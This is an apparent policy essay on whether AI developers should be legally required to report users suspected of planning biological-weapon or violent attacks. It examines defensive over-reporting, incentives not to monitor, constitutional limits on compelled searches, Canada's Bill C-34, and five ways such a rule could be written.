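People who must report can tell when the duty applies if its trigger is recognisable. The best example is child abuse material. NCMEC's staff examine an image at least three times before adding its digital fingerprint to a shared list, and software at 78 companies can then find copies automatically. But a clear trigger can still be useless if it has little to do with danger. American banks must also report nearly every cash transaction above $10,000, which requires no judgment. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened only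 about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in FinCEN's search system from 2014 to 2023.

For biological misuse, a trigger based on dangerous subjects would resemble the cash rule, since it would flag working virologists every day. A better trigger would combine the subject with something about the user, as the explosives regulation does when it requires sellers to notice customers who cannot explain what they want. Reviewers would still need judgment, but they could apply such a trigger more consistently than a general instruction to report anyone who seems dangerous.

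Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told The New York Times that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". American tax investigators try to solve this with teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to review bank reports and assign the promising ones to an agency. These teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS, though investigators might have found some of that money anyway.

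The police officer nearest to the user in the worked case probably knows less about pathogens than the reviewer. A suitable recipient for reports needs access to a biologist, a discreet way to check on the user, and enough staff to look at each file. If it has none of these, requiring more referrals would mainly move unread files from the developer to the police.

Feedback is the condition governments most often neglect. GAO found in 2022 that FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive information about which reports were useful, because most law enforcement agencies did not record how they used them. Congress had told the Department of Justice to compile yearly figures on the reports' use, such as how many arrests and convictions they helped bring about, but none of the agencies the department approached supplied the figures. FinCEN now holds regular meetings with banks and investigators,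 and the tax investigators started their own feedback programme in March 2025. The EU's explosives regulation requires member states to organise regular exchanges between sellers and the police.

NCMEC offers a small example of what feedback can do. It tells companies when their reports consistently lack important information. More than half of the 2025 reports from twelve companies did not show where the offence took place, and NCMEC published those companies' names. They included Amazon's AI service, xAI and Character.AI's parent company. Early in 2026 NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr. The publicity may have helped as much as the advice, and a few months is a short time to judge.

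AI developers need feedback more than banks do, because they have much less experience. A developer can learn how many of its referrals were justified only if the police tell it. If the reviewer in the worked case refers the user and never hears whether officers found a doctoral student or a laboratory in a garage, the next ambiguous file will be just as hard to judge.

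## How would a duty change what developers look for and whom they report?

A duty to report usually penalizes only the failure to report a real case. A developer can avoid that penalty by reporting almost everyone it has doubts about. If the duty applies only when the developer knows about misuse, the developer can also try to learn less about what its users do. Both responses might be legal, and both would make the duty less useful.

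### Crying wolf

Defensive reporting means reporting weak suspicions in order to avoid a penalty for missing a real case. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, used a model of banks and money laundering to explain how this can make reports worthless. The model works as follows:

1. A bank monitors a transfer and gets a high or low signal about whether it is criminal. The signal is right more often than not, but never certain.
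2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey everything it knows.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, and can go only by whether the bank reported the transfer.
4. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer.

With no fine, the bank has no reason to monitor or report anything. With a moderate fine, it reports the transfers with a high signal, so investigators know which ones to examine. With a very large fine, even transfers with a low signal are too risky to leave unreported, so the bank reports everything and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing.

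Suppose that, in the earlier example of a service with five real pursuers of a biological weapon, the police have enough biologists to investigate 50 files properly. If the developer's staff review the flags first, 50 of the files they send will include nearly four real pursuers on average. If the developer forwards all 5,000 or so automatic flags and the police pick 50 at random, they will find a real pursuer in about one of every 22 such samples.

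The American record up to 2004 fits the model. According to Takáts, FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. But this is weak evidence that the fines caused the problem, because the data are national totals for a few years, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed American law enforcement's priorities during that period.

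Evidence from Europe is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. In the Netherlands, where the authorities relied more on cooperation, companies filed fewer reports and the information in them improved. Pressure on companies therefore doesn't have to produce defensive reporting. Inspectors can examine how carefully a company makes its decisions, while a fine for a missed case depends on how one decision turned out.

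AI developers also differ from the banks in the model because they can send the police the conversations themselves. An officer who received all three weeks of questions would have most of the reviewer's evidence. But this helps only if the officer has the time and training to read them, which becomes less likely as more files arrive.

### A threshold for reporting

A formula shows how low a company's threshold for reporting could fall. Let *p* be the chance that a case is real, *L* the penalty for missing a real case, *c* the cost of making a report, and *F* the penalty for an unfounded report.

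A company that reports pays *c* whatever happens, and pays *F* as well if the user is harmless. Its expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*. A company that stays silent expects to pay *pL*. Reporting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*c* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*)

Suppose *L* is $10 million, a report costs $200 in staff time, and nobody penalises unfounded reports. The threshold is then $200 divided by $10 million, or 0.002%. An automatic flag in the earlier example had a 0.09% chance of being right, which is 45 times the threshold. The developer would save money by sending every flag to the police unread, and would have little reason to employ the reviewer.

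Much smaller penalties could have the same effect. With *L* at $850,000, the maximum penalty for a large American provider's first failure to report child abuse material, the threshold is still only about 0.024%. If the law binds the reviewer personally, the threshold could be even lower, because the reviewer risks a conviction by not reporting, and filing a report takes only a few minutes of paid time.

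The result depends on how often missed cases come to light. If the authorities discover a missed pursuer only after a successful attack, and one pursuer in a hundred succeeds, the expected penalty falls from $10 million to $100,000. The threshold for reporting then rises to 0.2%, so an unread flag is no longer worth sending, though a reviewed file with a 7.5% chance of being real is still worth reporting.

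The chance of discovery also explains why Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder and so finds more of the cases that banks missed, which already puts more pressure on the banks. A legislature worried about biological weapons would probably want to set the highest fine it could instead.

Under a permission to intervene, there is no legal penalty for silence. If *L* were really zero, the formula implies that no company would report anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI do report users, so they must have other reasons, such as conscience or fear of bad publicity and lawsuits. Those fears are presumably stronger since Tumbler Ridge, and they can encourage some defensive reporting without any new law.

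A report can also cost the developer much more than $200. Marple told The New York Times that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology, because a referral shows the police how the chatbot responded. If the model had helped the user in the worked case, the developer would have a selfish reason not to report. A penalty for failing to report would at least counteract that reason.

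### Penalising honest mistakes

With *F* at zero, the company ignores the harm a mistaken report does to the user. A legislature could try to correct this by charging companies for unfounded reports. For large penalties, raising the threshold to 5% would require *F* to be roughly a nineteenth of *L*, or about $526,000 when *L* is $10 million.

Even a sensible referral often concerns a harmless person. A developer that referred all 54 users who remained after human review in the earlier example would be wrong in 50 cases. It would owe about $26 million for doing what the law was meant to encourage. A small developer might go bankrupt, and a large one might wait for near certainty before referring anyone or stop looking for misuse.

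It would also be hard to decide which reports were unfounded. If the police search a flat and find no pathogens, the user may just be a student, or may have been several months from acquiring some. With half a million dollars at stake, the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate its suspicions and dispute the result with the police, who need an honest account of its doubts. A penalty for sending reports that nobody had read would avoid most of these problems, because an honest reviewer could always escape it by reading the report.

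Takáts suggests three other remedies, including a lower fine for missed cases and a fee for every report. If *F* stays at zero and a report costs $200, a 5% threshold requires an *L* of only $4,000, which is too little to make a large developer do anything. With a fee for every report, nobody would have to decide whether a report was unfounded, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. But with *L* at $10 million, the fee would be about $500,000, and companies would pay it even for their best reports.

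The third remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that exempts a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Bank supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. This suits developers better than the other two remedies because it rewards careful review. A developer that had a specialist read the file and recorded a reason for not referring the user would have less to fear if the decision turned out badly.

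### The reward for not looking

A developer could avoid a duty that depends on knowledge by not learning about misuse. In the worked case, it could make its classifier less sensitive or delete conversations every night, so that nobody could read three weeks of them together. Under Lior's proposal, which requires human review, it could leave the flags unread.

A developer could also build a service that it cannot look into. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a WhatsApp mode, launched in May 2026, that prevents Meta from reading users' conversations with its AI. Hackers and litigants cannot easily obtain those conversations either, which benefits users, but Meta cannot step in if a user is planning an attack.

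Present law only permits developers to report misuse, yet it already gives them some reason not to look for it. OpenAI is in a more difficult position over Tumbler Ridge than over Florida State University because its staff had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. A duty to report would strengthen the incentive not to look.

Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who told the reviewer to stop reading after the second week, because the file was getting worrying, could meet both requirements. A developer that never built a classifier probably would not, because it may be almost certain that some user is dangerous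 without thinking this likely of any particular user.

A separate duty to monitor would deal with that developer directly. Canada's Bill C-34 comes close to imposing one. Under section 51, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. In an Epoch Times article, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues that companies could comply only by monitoring everything. He is probably right that an automatic system would have to process every conversation, though a person would not have to read them all.

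Sending reports to a body of trained assessors instead of the police would not reduce this monitoring. Diab points out that the assessors would still depend on developers scanning private conversations, and would receive the same fragments of conversation without the facts of the user's life. The police may have those facts, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, where they had made several mental-health calls to the attacker's home and had seized guns there. A report is most useful when an officer can combine it with such a record, but defensive reporting would use up the time this takes.

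In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange argues that a developer breaches its fiduciary duty by failing to know, whatever it suspected and even if knowing would not have prevented the harm. Lange accepts systems that developers cannot look into, but only if the real reason is privacy, and would require documented procedures so that others can examine that reason. Reviewers with no commercial ties to the developer would check any claim that monitoring was too expensive and could publish their findings.

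This works better as a standard for good conduct than as a rule for a court, because companies often have several reasons for one decision. A developer that wanted both to protect privacy and to reduce its liability would document the privacy reason.

### Constitutional limits on compelled searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government and its agents, but does not apply to a private company acting on its own. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how private and government searches can become mixed. AOL's automatic filter matched one of four images attached to a customer's email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, as federal law required, and an analyst there opened it and viewed all four images.

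The court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity because Congress had given it law enforcement powers that no private person has. The court also held that, even if NCMEC was not a governmental entity, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had looked at more than AOL had, so the government could not rely on AOL's private search. In a second decision, *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the court still let prosecutors use the evidence because NCMEC had relied on the statute in good faith.

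American courts have generally treated a company as a private party, not an agent of the government, if it searches for its own reasons and the law only requires it to report what it finds. A statute that compelled developers to search every conversation for signs of a weapon would be much harder to defend. The searches would probably count as the government's, and the government normally needs a warrant based on evidence about a particular person. Courts usually exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search, so the police might prevent an attack and prosecutors might then be unable to convict the person who planned it.

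Making the searches formally voluntary would not always solve the problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), as the Tenth Circuit explains, federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and only allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court treated both kinds of test as government searches because of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation". If officials press developers hard enough to scan conversations, a defence lawyer could argue that the scans are government searches even if the law only permits them. The letters that American prosecutors sent to AI companies in December 2026 would probably not be enough pressure on their own.

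The Court did uphold the railway tests, because they served public safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. A government could make the same argument about preventing an epidemic. But a referral is meant to involve the police, and in 2001 the Court refused to apply this reasoning to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police.

The law is also unsettled on how much privacy users have in chatbot conversations. Under an older American rule, people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) noted in May that federal courts had apparently not decided whether this rule covers chatbot histories. The next month, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held six to three that police conduct a search when they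 obtain phone location records from a technology company (WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026)). That decision strengthens users' claim to privacy, although typing a question to a chatbot is a more deliberate disclosure than carrying a phone.

This question largely doesn't arise when developers volunteer referrals. According to TechSpot, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to official requests in the second half of 2025. It volunteered over 200 referrals in one quarter of 2026.

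In the European Union, member states cannot impose a general duty to monitor on a hosting service. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled out an order that would have made a social network filter all its users' files for copyright infringements. In 2019 the court allowed national courts to order a company to remove copies of a post they had found illegal, provided the company did not have to assess each copy for itself. Software cannot find a weapon project by looking for copies, because someone has to assess what the user means. A national law requiring such a search would therefore be difficult to reconcile with these decisions.

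The EU ban still allows developers to monitor voluntarily, and it may not cover chatbots that fall outside the Digital Services Act. Where it applies, it limits national governments' power to remove developers' incentive to avoid looking for misuse.

Canadian users may keep some constitutional protection even after a developer finds evidence of misuse. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids unreasonable searches by the state. In *R v Buhay* (2003), security guards at a bus station found marijuana in a rented locker and told the police, who took it without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not agents of the state, but that the police had still breached the Charter. By analogy, police might need a judge's approval to use the reviewer's file as evidence, at least if there was no emergency, whether the developer had to make the referral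 or chose to.

### What users would lose

A duty would probably lead to more mistaken police visits, which already happen. On 3 April 2026 an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* reports that the FBI had alerted the French authorities. The police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only put questions to an AI. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors then kept him in hospital against his will. The arrest may have got him treatment he needed, or it may have frightened a sick man who would never have hurt anyone.

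Voluntary referrals can also work well. In August, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and the police arrested him, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). A duty would add little in a case that clear. It would mainly affect files like the one in the worked case, which a developer might choose not to report but would report if it faced a large penalty for staying silent.

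Fear of being reported may also keep people who need help from speaking up. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear coercive treatment. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, people viewed Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects less often and made fewer searches for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. These studies concern doctors and government surveillance, so they are indirect evidence about chatbots. If chatbot users react similarly, a doctoral student might stop asking legitimate questions about pathogens, and someone with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to anyone.

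Users can have this fear even when reporting is only permitted, as the angry reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement showed. A broad duty would probably make the fear worse, but a narrow one might not, because users currently cannot find out which facts would lead a company to report them. Cheon and colleagues argue that publishing specific criteria could reduce the chilling effect, and a statute would have to make at least some criteria public.

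Some users could move to models they download and run themselves, where no developer can see the conversation. Their new model need not be much weaker, because the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, though the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. The largest of these models need expensive hardware, but users can rent it.

The users most likely to leave hosted services are those with something serious to hide and the skill to hide it. They have the same reason to leave if the law only permits reporting, because several developers already say they may report users. A well-publicised duty would make the risk more obvious and extend it to every hosted service, so switching developers would no longer help. Users who left would also escape the classifiers that block dangerous answers, which protect the public even when nobody makes a report.

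## How could a duty be written, and what is before legislators?

How much damage a duty to report could do depends largely on its wording. A statute can penalise a company for missing a single case or only for lacking a sensible procedure, and it can require reports to go to the local police or to someone who understands pathogens. Canada's parliament is considering a bill that addresses many of these choices and comes close to imposing a duty to report but does not impose one.

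### Canada's Bill C-34

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. The bill covers a chatbot only if it can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, among other conditions. The chatbot must also have more users than a threshold the cabinet will set, unless the cabinet designates it as a significant risk. A popular general assistant would almost certainly be covered, but a specialised laboratory tool might not be, even though it could be more useful to someone pursuing a biological weapon.

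Companies that run these chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly". The main parts are:

- They must take adequate steps to reduce the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content.
- They must do the same for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging violence or posing as a human being.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. The same applies to suicide and self-harm.

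The crisis rule would not affect the worked case, because the user has asked questions and expressed no intention. The rule on harmful content may not cover it either. That rule covers training someone for terrorism, but the bill defines terrorism by its political, religious or ideological purpose. It also covers inciting violence, but only if the content actively encourages or threatens violence. A calm technical answer to a user whose motive is unknown may not fit either category. The Commission could close this gap by adding help with biological weapons to the list of harmful behaviour.

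### When companies "should" tell the police

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. In *R v Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reasonable suspicion requires a reasonable possibility based on objective facts, a lower standard than probability. Section 17 requires only a suspicion of a risk, so the worked case could well meet it, even with a 7.5% chance that the user is dangerous. The section doesn't mention imminence or an identifiable victim. The Commission could choose narrower circumstances, and would have to consult the police and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines.

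Ignoring the guidelines would not in itself break the law, because the penalties apply to breaches of the Act, its regulations and the Commission's orders. But a court hearing a negligence claim might use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The Commission may also be able to make some notifications compulsory. Section 52 lets it prescribe measures for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the wording seems broad enough to include a call to the police. But another section suggests that Parliament means to keep that decision for itself. That section requires the minister to start a review of the Act within three years of the section taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to oblige companies to notify the police. The question for the review uses the same low threshold as section 17, which is reasonable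 for advice but would produce a very large number of reports as an obligation.

Each company would also have to publish a digital safety plan. The plan must describe the criteria, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police, so a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. It must also state how many notifications the company made and to which agencies. The published version must leave out the circumstances of those notifications and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians would still learn more about referrals than they did from OpenAI, which gave only a total for the third quarter of 2026.

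The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day counts separately. Disobeying a Commission order is an offence, with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of revenue. A company has a defence if it exercised due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent the breach.

These penalties suit a company that never built a crisis protocol, but they would be dangerous if Parliament attached them to a single missed referral. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% penalty is $600 million. If a report cost $200, the threshold formula given earlier would make it worth reporting anyone with more than a one-in-three-million chance of being dangerous.

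The bill gives no new protection from lawsuits to a company that notifies the police, and no specific remedy to a user whom the company wrongly reports. Employees can, however, write to the Commission about the company's compliance and ask it to keep their names confidential. A reviewer whose managers had refused to make a referral could do this, but the refusal would not in itself breach the Act.

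The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to its heritage committee. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the minister can decide which amendments succeed. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hatred and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

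The police guidelines could take much longer than the bill, because the Commission that must write them does not exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative member who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. If Parliament then waits for the minister's review, a duty to report could easily be four or five years away.

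### Too weak for British Columbia, too strong for others

The Government of British Columbia (2026) called the bill "a promising step". But CKCC The Raven 100.7 reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had wanted a clear national threshold requiring platforms to identify and report credible threats of violence. According to CJME, the province asked for compulsory reporting after learning that OpenAI had not told the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

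Sharma is right that the bill leaves the final decision with the company. Requiring companies to identify threats, as she asks, would in effect require them to look for threats. Section 12 of the bill expressly does not require companies to search for harmful content.

In September Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability". The prime minister, Mark Carney, did not commit to this, and the justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, the Canadian law professor who has questioned compulsory reporting, agreed that no change was needed, telling The Canadian Press that existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. That may be true where a chatbot encouraged violence, but it is less convincing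 where the model responded appropriately and a reviewer stayed silent, because Canada has no general offence of failing to report a planned murder.

Privacy advocates make the opposite complaint about compulsory reporting. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that making AI companies report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance, and notes that the government resisted pressure to require it after Tumbler Ridge. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that such a duty is a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, whereas better design could prevent the situation from arising. That argument is a good reason not to rely on reporting alone, but it is weaker in the worked case, where a referral could come months before an attack and the model may already have refused everything it should.

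The bill would protect the privacy of chatbot users less than that of people who message each other. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that the Act would leave out private messaging to preserve privacy. But the exclusion in section 11 applies only to social media and other online services, so the Act would cover words typed to a chatbot even though it would exclude the same words in a message to a friend.

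The blogger arcanistzed argues in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the bill's chatbot provisions are too vague, and the bill's text supports this. For social media, the bill lists factors for judging whether a company's measures are adequate, and it exempts companies from taking measures that unreasonably limit expression. The equivalent section on chatbots includes neither the factors nor the exemption, so a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions.

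### Florida, California and the European Union

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general pushed for companies to be liable for their chatbots' role in crimes, Law360 reported. Such liability differs from a duty to refer. If the model in the worked case refused every dangerous request, the developer would face little risk under such a law, whatever the reviewer did with the file. If the model gave real help, the developer would have a reason to stop the attack, but also a reason to keep the conversations from the police. Legislators could reduce that conflict by counting a quick referral in the company's favour.

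The California bill on companion chatbots described earlier would require a company to pause a conversation after repeated threats, but would leave the next step to the company's own policy. The European Union may be able to impose a duty without a new statute. If a court or the European Commission confirmed that chatbots that store conversations are hosting services, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act would require their providers to report suspected threats to life.

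### Five ways to write the rule

**Protected discretion** leaves the decision with the developer and shields it from lawsuits over honest mistakes. Geist's objection to surveillance supports this approach, as does the Yahoo security chief's worry that compulsion could turn companies into agents of the government. The shield removes one reason to stay silent without adding a penalty that would encourage defensive reporting. But a company can still ignore a serious case for commercial reasons. The legislature should at least withhold the protection from a company that forwards files nobody has read.

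A **published policy** rule would require each developer to have a referral policy, publish it and follow it. New York University's *Between 988 and 911*, with human-reviewed referrals and discretion in doubtful cases, is the closest model. Users would know in advance what might lead to a report, and a regulator could check whether the company had followed its policy. But a company that can be punished only for breaking its own rules will want undemanding ones, so a statute would have to prescribe some of the contents, such as who decides and how quickly. Bill C-34 requires a company to disclose any policy it has, but doesn't require it to adopt one.

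A **duty to report threats** would apply once a reviewer concluded that a threat was credible, specific and imminent. British Columbia has requested a similar but broader duty. Lior's narrow duty, which she bases on the company's special knowledge of the threat, is also similar. Such a rule is easy to explain to reviewers and would produce few mistaken reports. However, it might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI said after the attack that its 2025 review of the account had found no credible and imminent plan.

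Diab has examined another option, in which developers report to a **specialist body** of trained assessors, who decide what to pass to the police. They would probably judge reports better than content moderators and could compare reports from several companies, but Diab warns that they too would see only fragments of conversations. The body would also accumulate many private conversations, mostly from harmless people, so the law would need strict rules on deleting them.

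Marple proposes **suspicious-activity reports** like those that banks file. Regular reports would let outsiders check the companies' safety systems, as he wants, and investigators could search the reports later, when a name came up in another case. But the banks' experience suggests that most reports would lead to no inquiry.

These authors leave many details open. The table fills the gaps with the choices that seem to fit each approach best.

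| | Protected discretion | Published policy | Duty to report threats | Specialist body | Suspicious-activity reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Honest belief that someone may be in danger | The policy's criteria, above a legal minimum | Reviewer finds a credible, specific and imminent threat | Reviewer reasonably suspects preparation for serious violence | Company suspects, or has reason to suspect, such preparation |
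| Recipient | Any suitable authority | The authority named in the policy | Police | The body, which forwards serious cases | A central database open to investigators |
| Deadline | None | Set by the policy | At once | One day if urgent, otherwise a week | 30 days, as for most bank reports, with a call at once if urgent |
| Fault | None for silence | Failing to follow the policy | Knowingly failing to report | Knowingly or recklessly failing to report | Carelessness is enough |
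| Good-faith protection | Yes, if a person read the file | Yes, for referrals within the policy | Yes | Yes, including for honest doubts | Yes, and very broad |
| Remedy for a wrongly reported user | Complaint to the company | Later notice and a complaint to the regulator | Later notice and correction of police records | Deletion and a right of appeal | None on the banking model, because reports are secret |
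| Company size | No adjustment needed | A standard short policy for small firms | Same rule for all | Small firms may ask the body to assess a file | Full system only for large firms |

The duty to report threats and the specialist-body rule depend on what a reviewer has concluded, so a company could try to avoid reaching conclusions. A legislature could respond by setting a time limit for reading the most serious kind of flag. A company that had built a detection system could then not leave those flags unread, though no company would have to build one.

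Remedies for users are the least developed part of these proposals. A student cannot correct a report without knowing it exists, but telling the student immediately could alert a real attacker. The police could notify the user after closing the inquiry, unless a judge allowed a longer delay. Compensation could come from a public fund, since the public benefits from the referral. The developer would then have no financial reason to defend a mistaken report or to wait for certainty before reporting.

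Adjusting a duty to a company's size is harder for biological weapons than for most online harms. Small companies cannot afford a team of virologists, but a single user of a small service could cause a catastrophe. Bill C-34 lets the cabinet regulate a small chatbot that poses a significant risk, which is more sensible than a fixed exemption for small services. Giving small companies cheap access to outside experts would help even more.

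### The worked case under the five designs

Suppose the reviewer has read the three weeks of conversations and consulted a biologist, who could not rule out misuse. There is still no threat, date or sign of physical materials.

| Design | Must the developer report? | If the user is a student | If the user is making a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected discretion | No, but it may | Depends on the company. A mistaken referral leaves the student with little recourse | The company may act early or never |
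| Published policy | Only if the policy covers slow, uncertain projects | The student could have read the policy beforehand | A good policy leads to a referral, and a vague one may not |
| Duty to report threats | No, because nothing is specific or imminent | No compulsory report | The duty begins only if the user reveals much more |
| Specialist body | Yes, if the remaining suspicion is reasonable | Assessors may clear the student without a police visit | Someone able to judge the science sees the file early |
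| Suspicious-activity reports | Yes | The report may stay in a database without the student's knowledge | Investigators may overlook the report unless another source names the user |

The duty to report threats is the only one of the four stronger designs that clearly does not cover this case, although it is probably the easiest to defend for a planned shooting. The specialist body gives the best result in the table, but only on the assumption that its staff are competent. With too few assessors, it would be another place where reports wait for review.

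The number of reports would also vary greatly. In the earlier example of a service with five real pursuers, a rule that applied only after a biologist's review would produce about 14 reports, three or four of them about real pursuers. Under a banking-style rule, a company worried about being accused of carelessness might report all 54 users left after the first human review without waiting for the biologist, or even all 5,000 or so automatic flags.

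### Should biological weapons have their own rule?

A test that requires an imminent attack or a named target works worst for biological weapons. The user may need months to prepare and may never choose particular victims. If the disease spreads, it could kill people in countries the attacker has never visited. By the time an attack is imminent, the user may have stopped using the model, leaving the reviewer nothing more to read.

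The possible scale of the harm is another reason for a separate rule, which could set a lower standard of evidence without applying it to everyone who writes something angry to a chatbot.

American criminal law offers a useful model for the wording. Section 175 of the federal criminal code punishes people who possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research, does not reasonably justify. The prosecution need not identify a victim or a date. A reporting rule could similarly ask whether the conversations have a plausible peaceful explanation. It might work like this:

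1. After a serious flag, someone with relevant scientific training reads the whole file.
2. If the questions point towards making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, the developer looks for a peaceful explanation. It can check what it knows about the user's institution or, where this seems safe, ask the user.
3. If no plausible explanation emerges, the developer reports within three days and states its doubts. It reports immediately if there is any sign of physical materials.
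4. A unit with its own biologists makes discreet inquiries and deletes the file if it clears the user.

The main objection is that the flags are too uncertain to support an obligation. Even after a biologist's review, about ten of the 14 people in the example would be harmless. The rule would also disadvantage people who cannot easily prove a good purpose, such as a novelist or a private person who dislikes being questioned. Some researchers might stop asking legitimate questions. Programmes that verify scientists in advance would help many researchers avoid these problems, but a student with no laboratory affiliation might not qualify.

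The strength of this objection depends mostly on who receives the report. A phone call to a university is a modest burden, and it seems reasonable to impose it on ten people to find three or four who want a weapon. An armed search of ten homes is much harder to justify. A police officer with no scientific advice may choose the search, because the officer cannot tell whether the danger is real and does not want to be responsible for missing it.

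The United States already has part of the necessary arrangement, since each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Bill C-34 names only the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, although the Commission could recommend a particular unit in its guidelines. A country with no suitable recipient should set one up before it obliges developers to report. Its legislature could pass the rule and delay its start until the recipient is in place.

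Legislators would also have to defend their choice of which weapons the duty covers. Chemical and radiological weapons can kill many people too, and an attacker may not name a target for those either. A rule limited to pathogens that spread between people would be the easiest to justify, because the harm could keep growing after the attack. But it would leave out anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person but could kill thousands if released over a city. A definition based on how many people a weapon could kill would avoid that problem, but the reviewer would have to estimate casualties from a chat.

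Real cases would be too rare for anyone to show statistically that such a rule prevented attacks. But with so few reports, an independent auditor could read every file each year, find out what the inquiries revealed, and recommend changing the threshold if nearly all the reports concerned students.
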